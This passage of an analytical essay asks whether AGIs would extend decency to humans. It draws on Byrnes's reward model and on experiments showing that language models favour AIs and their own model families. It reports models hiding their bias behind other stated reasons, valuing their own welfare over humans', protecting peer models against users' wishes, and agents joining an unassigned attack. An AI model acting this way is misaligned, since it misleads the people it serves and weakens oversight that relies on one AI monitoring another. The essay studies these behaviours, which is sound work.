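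Byrnes traces most human decency to two drives, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the other person is thinking about you. In an earlier post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he writes that if a woman called Zoe is paying attention to him and seems pleased, he feels good, so he comes to want her to like him and what he is doing. In time, people also imagine what those they admire would think of them, and this becomes pride in being honest or kind.

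Both drives can also work in reverse, so that people enjoy seeing an enemy suffer or provoking one. Byrnes would leave these reversed forms out of an AGI, and Choi and Bowles's model more or less supports that choice. But Tajfel's boys discriminated against classmates who were not their enemies, so leaving out spite would not remove favouritism.

Sympathy alone could also be dangerous, since an AGI that wanted only to maximise human pleasure might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, because someone who takes pride in respecting other people's wishes will not drug them against their will.

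### Who sets off the drives

An AGI with these drives would still need some way to tell who deserves its sympathy. Byrnes thinks the human brain starts with innate cues for recognising other people, including faces, ways of walking, the sounds of speech and soft touch. These cues reliably pick out relatives and hardly ever pick out bacteria. People differ on the cases in between, such as whether they care about flies. They can also change their minds, for instance when they read about bees or their friends start to care about bees.

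An AGI might care about too many kinds of things and spend resources that humans need on the welfare of teddy bears. It might also care about too few, and be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria. People are sometimes this indifferent to one another, partly because empathising with someone who is suffering is unpleasant and shutting them out is easier.

Copying human social drives into an AGI would leave open whom it regarded as one of its own. The cues that trigger these drives in humans developed among creatures that all had human bodies, so a second AGI that spoke warmly and quickly might trigger them more strongly than a human typing slowly. And slaves in the American South had faces and voices like everyone else, so even cues that work properly do not guarantee decent treatment.

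Approval Reward could make things worse. If AGIs worked mostly with other AGIs, they would get most of their approval from each other. Each would then take pride in whatever the others admired, which might not include kindness to humans. Many white southerners kept quiet about slavery because they cared a great deal about one another's good opinion.

Designers would have some control over this. Byrnes suggests using ordinary face and speech recognition software to direct an AGI's sympathy towards people. He would tune it to people and not to animals, because he thinks AGIs would treat animals well if people wanted them to. The AGI could learn sympathy from watching videos of people, but it would need live conversations with them to start wanting their approval. Its programmers could also choose whose approval it wanted, which parents cannot do for their teenagers.

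An AGI that wants one person's approval may learn to look honest to that person, because looking honest is easier than being honest. Byrnes prefers a less direct route to honesty, in which pride grows out of something the AGI already likes. Someone who loves wine will tend to admire other wine lovers and become proud of their own knowledge of wine. Similarly, an AGI that hated being confused might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and take pride in telling the truth. Byrnes explains his own honesty this way, and admits that copying his own temperament into a machine may sound suspicious.

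This might produce an honest AGI, but an AGI could be honest without counting humans as fellows. The Athenian envoys at Melos, for example, were frank about what they meant to do. AGIs that designed their own successors might also drop the software that directed their sympathy towards human faces.

### Would decency survive extreme inequality?

Byrnes was long undecided about whether decent behaviour depends on a rough balance of power, and presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A sufficiently capable AGI could tell lies that nobody could catch, so it would not imagine being caught. If it still wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. On this view, Approval Reward leads people to cooperate when they can shame one another, but it would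 not restrain an AGI that no human could shame.

The optimist replies that people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character, who cannot catch them falling short. Byrnes noticed that he worries about getting caught in lies that would not upset the other person, yet will happily annoy people by disagreeing in public. So he seems to care more about being honest and correct than about avoiding disapproval. The optimist adds that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble.

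The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional reminders from real people, since isolation and unchecked power tend to corrupt. The optimist hopes that designers could find out why humans need these reminders and adjust the cause in an AGI. Byrnes concludes that some decent motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain kinds of minds, and that this will not happen automatically.

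The historical evidence is mixed. Southern masters had nearly absolute power, and many used it brutally even though they cared about their reputations, because the people whose opinions mattered to them did the same. The optimist can point to the British campaigners who considered the slave trade a national sin and acted for Africans who could neither reward nor shame them. That kind of pride can protect powerless people if the proud consider it shameful to mistreat them.

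Byrnes also worries that an AGI might respect every social norm while slowly changing the norms. The Cape Colony's parliament did something similar when it kept the vote colour-blind but gradually tightened the conditions for it. The optimist thinks that an AGI with real pride in its conduct would notice the drift and object, because it could see further ahead than a parliament or a culture can.

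### Do language models favour AIs over humans?

Nobody can yet test an AGI, but researchers have run many experiments on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. These experiments can show whether group bias appears in AI systems that nobody designed to have it, and what strengthens or weakens it. But they cannot predict how AGIs would treat humans who had no power over them. Today's models learn mostly by imitating human writing, and developers then train them to be considerate to people, who can retrain them or switch them off. An AGI might learn differently and be under nobody's control.

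*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) compared how 77 language models completed sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models trained only to imitate text favoured "us" and disparaged others, as did some of those with further training. The models may have been imitating the way people write, so this is weak evidence of what they would do for a group of their own.

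Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, repeated Tajfel's experiment with 64 AI agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model. The agents played pupils at one school. Each divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns. Lower-numbered columns favoured the agent's own group, and column 7 treated both recipients about equally. In one version, the researchers split the agents into two groups at random. In the other, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human. The researchers also varied how much the other group lost for each point that an agent's own group gained.

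| Loss to the other group for each point gained | Average column when the other group was AI | Average column when the other group was human |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than the gain | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal to the gain | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Smaller than the gain | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients were in the same group, the averages were between 6.4 and 7.1 in both versions. The agents therefore favoured their own group over other AIs but treated humans about as well as themselves. In the middle row, column 4 gave 15 points to the agent's own group and 9 to the other, while column 7 gave each 12. In the harshest case, one agent chose column 1, which gave its groupmate 19 points and took 14 from the other pupil. It explained that it wanted to support its own group.

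This is the reverse of a Herrenvolk, since the humans were better off than the AI outsiders. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of fairness towards humans that overrides their usual bias. But the bias returned when the agents were unsure whether the other group was human. In Athens, slaves benefited because citizens could not be sure who was a slave, but here uncertainty left humans less protected. That would be a problem for anyone who deals with AIs online and cannot prove they are human. The setting was also rather artificial, because the agents were pretending to be schoolchildren and the points had no real consequences.

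AI systems can also disadvantage people without identifying them as human. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave models pairs of texts about the same item, one by a human and one by a language model, and asked which they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever came first. They also asked human research assistants to choose, without telling them who wrote each text.

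| Who wrote the AI text | Item | Models chose the AI's version | Humans chose the AI's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% |

Human judges preferred the AI texts as often as the models did only for the films that GPT-3.5 described, which suggests that the models didn't prefer AI texts simply because they were better. The comparison used 13 human judges, with six for each kind of item, and models that are now old. After critics questioned the comparison, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reply to Yu et al* that the human texts were a fair standard, because professionals often write product descriptions and researchers put a lot of effort into abstracts.

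The models may also have favoured a familiar style more than AI authorship itself. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models screening job applicants tend to favour text they generated themselves. Either preference puts applicants who write their own letters at much the same disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for AI help with their writing or lose out to those who do. If AI agents later traded on their own account, the same preference could gradually push humans out of markets without any AI deciding to exclude them. Rhodesia's race-neutral voting rules had a similar effect on Africans.

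### How a model weighs its own welfare

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models directly what they preferred. They presented two possible states of the world, made the model pick one, and repeated this for many pairs in both orders. From these choices they calculated how much a model seemed to value different amounts of each thing. For *N* units of a good, they fitted the curve

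*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are numbers that differ from one good to another. Two amounts are worth the same if their *U* is equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 1 for two goods but *b* is 2.3 higher for the first. One unit of the first is then worth about ten of the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

By this measure, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. It also valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, though it might deny this if asked directly. Larger models generally had more consistent preferences, which makes it harder to dismiss the answers as random.

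Still, the model had to answer "A" or "B" and could not say that it had no wellbeing or that all people count equally. A ratio researchers infer from many such answers may not determine what the model does when a person needs help. In the same experiments, larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, so not all the results suggest danger.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences grew more alike as the models grew larger, probably because developers train them on much the same data. Many models moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves spread. If AGIs are alike and prefer their own kind, they would more easily form a single group.

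### The lines between AI families

In newer tests, the clearest divisions are between AIs made by different companies. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo's *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested how five 2026 models treated other AIs. In one setting, a model managed an assistant that received abusive comments on its work. In another, two agents needed the same computers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 comforted the other agent, gave something up for it or otherwise seemed to consider its welfare 38 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 32 per cent for the other models.

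Claude and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro treated members of their own families better than they treated other models, while Grok 4.3 treated other Groks worse. Cassel and colleagues swapped the labels in a test of sharing resources, and Claude, like the boys in Bristol, responded to the label rather than to the actual model. It shared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 51 per cent of cases when GPT-5.5 was labelled as Claude, but with a real copy of Claude in only 15 per cent when the copy was labelled as GPT.

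Claude seldom mentioned this. When it shared with an agent labelled Claude, it usually said that sharing was efficient, and when it refused another model, it usually said that it had to focus on its own task. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar undisclosed bias towards a company. When asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower odds if the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than if the user was considering OpenAI. So people can't rely on an AI's own account to learn whom it favours.

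Cassel and colleagues' main tests included no human recipients, so the tests cannot show whether Claude would favor another Claude over a person. Cassel and colleagues mention a 2024 study of trust games in which most models sent less money to AI partners than to human ones. If divisions between AI families lasted among AGIs, humans could try to exploit them.

Claude nearly always helped an agent that expressed great distress, even when this set back its own task, but it rarely helped one that expressed moderate distress. When it reviewed conversations between agents, it always stepped in to stop abuse if this required almost no sacrifice, and did so less often as the sacrifice grew. Humans might do fairly well among AGIs of this sort if they could make their suffering known and helping them required little sacrifice.

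Claude also voiced more concern for larger models. The researchers asked it to build experiments that might harm 66 open models, if models can be harmed at all. The rank correlation between its concern and model size was 0.86, where 1 would mean that concern followed size exactly. In one case it wrote that lying to a very small model "isn't a meaningful ethical issue". Many people reason similarly about insects. An AGI that ranked minds by size could reason the same way about humans once it had far outgrown them, as in Agar's argument about higher moral status.

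Cassel and colleagues do not know whether genuine concern motivates any of this behaviour, since a model may be imitating human manners or treating all agents as part of one larger self. The behaviour could be dangerous either way, because developers often use one AI to watch another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that leading models sometimes protect one another even against their users' wishes. Cassel and colleagues also discuss a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which roughly 700 agents joined an attack that was not part of their task. The evaluation group METR found that they joined because they were generally inclined to help their peers, and that some risked their own scores to help the others. Choi and Bowles's simulated warriors also took risks for one another at outsiders' expense.

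### Cooperating with whoever is similar

AIs may also cooperate because they expect to make the same decisions, without caring about one another. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player could cooperate or cheat. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent.

Salib and Goldstein's example shows why this could matter. Each player gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. A lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Suppose the other player will make the same choice as you with probability *p*. Holding back then gives you 3,000*p* on average, and attacking gives you 1,000*p* + 5,000(1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

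Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since your choice does not cause the other player's. But six of the nine models behaved roughly in line with it. They always cheated when the stated similarity was zero, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini always cheated and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and never cooperated at higher levels.

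The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the common good. They cooperated less in games with more than two players, so it is unclear whether the effect could sustain cooperation across a whole society of AGIs. Gemini and Claude were also easy to fool, since they responded even to similarity scores that were pure noise.

Cooperation of this kind could make AGIs dependable partners for one another without giving them a reason to spare humans. An AGI could expect its copy to decide as it did, but no human thinks enough like an AGI for it to expect the same of them. Unlike the citizens of a Herrenvolk democracy, the AGIs could exclude humans without believing them inferior or even seeing themselves as a group.
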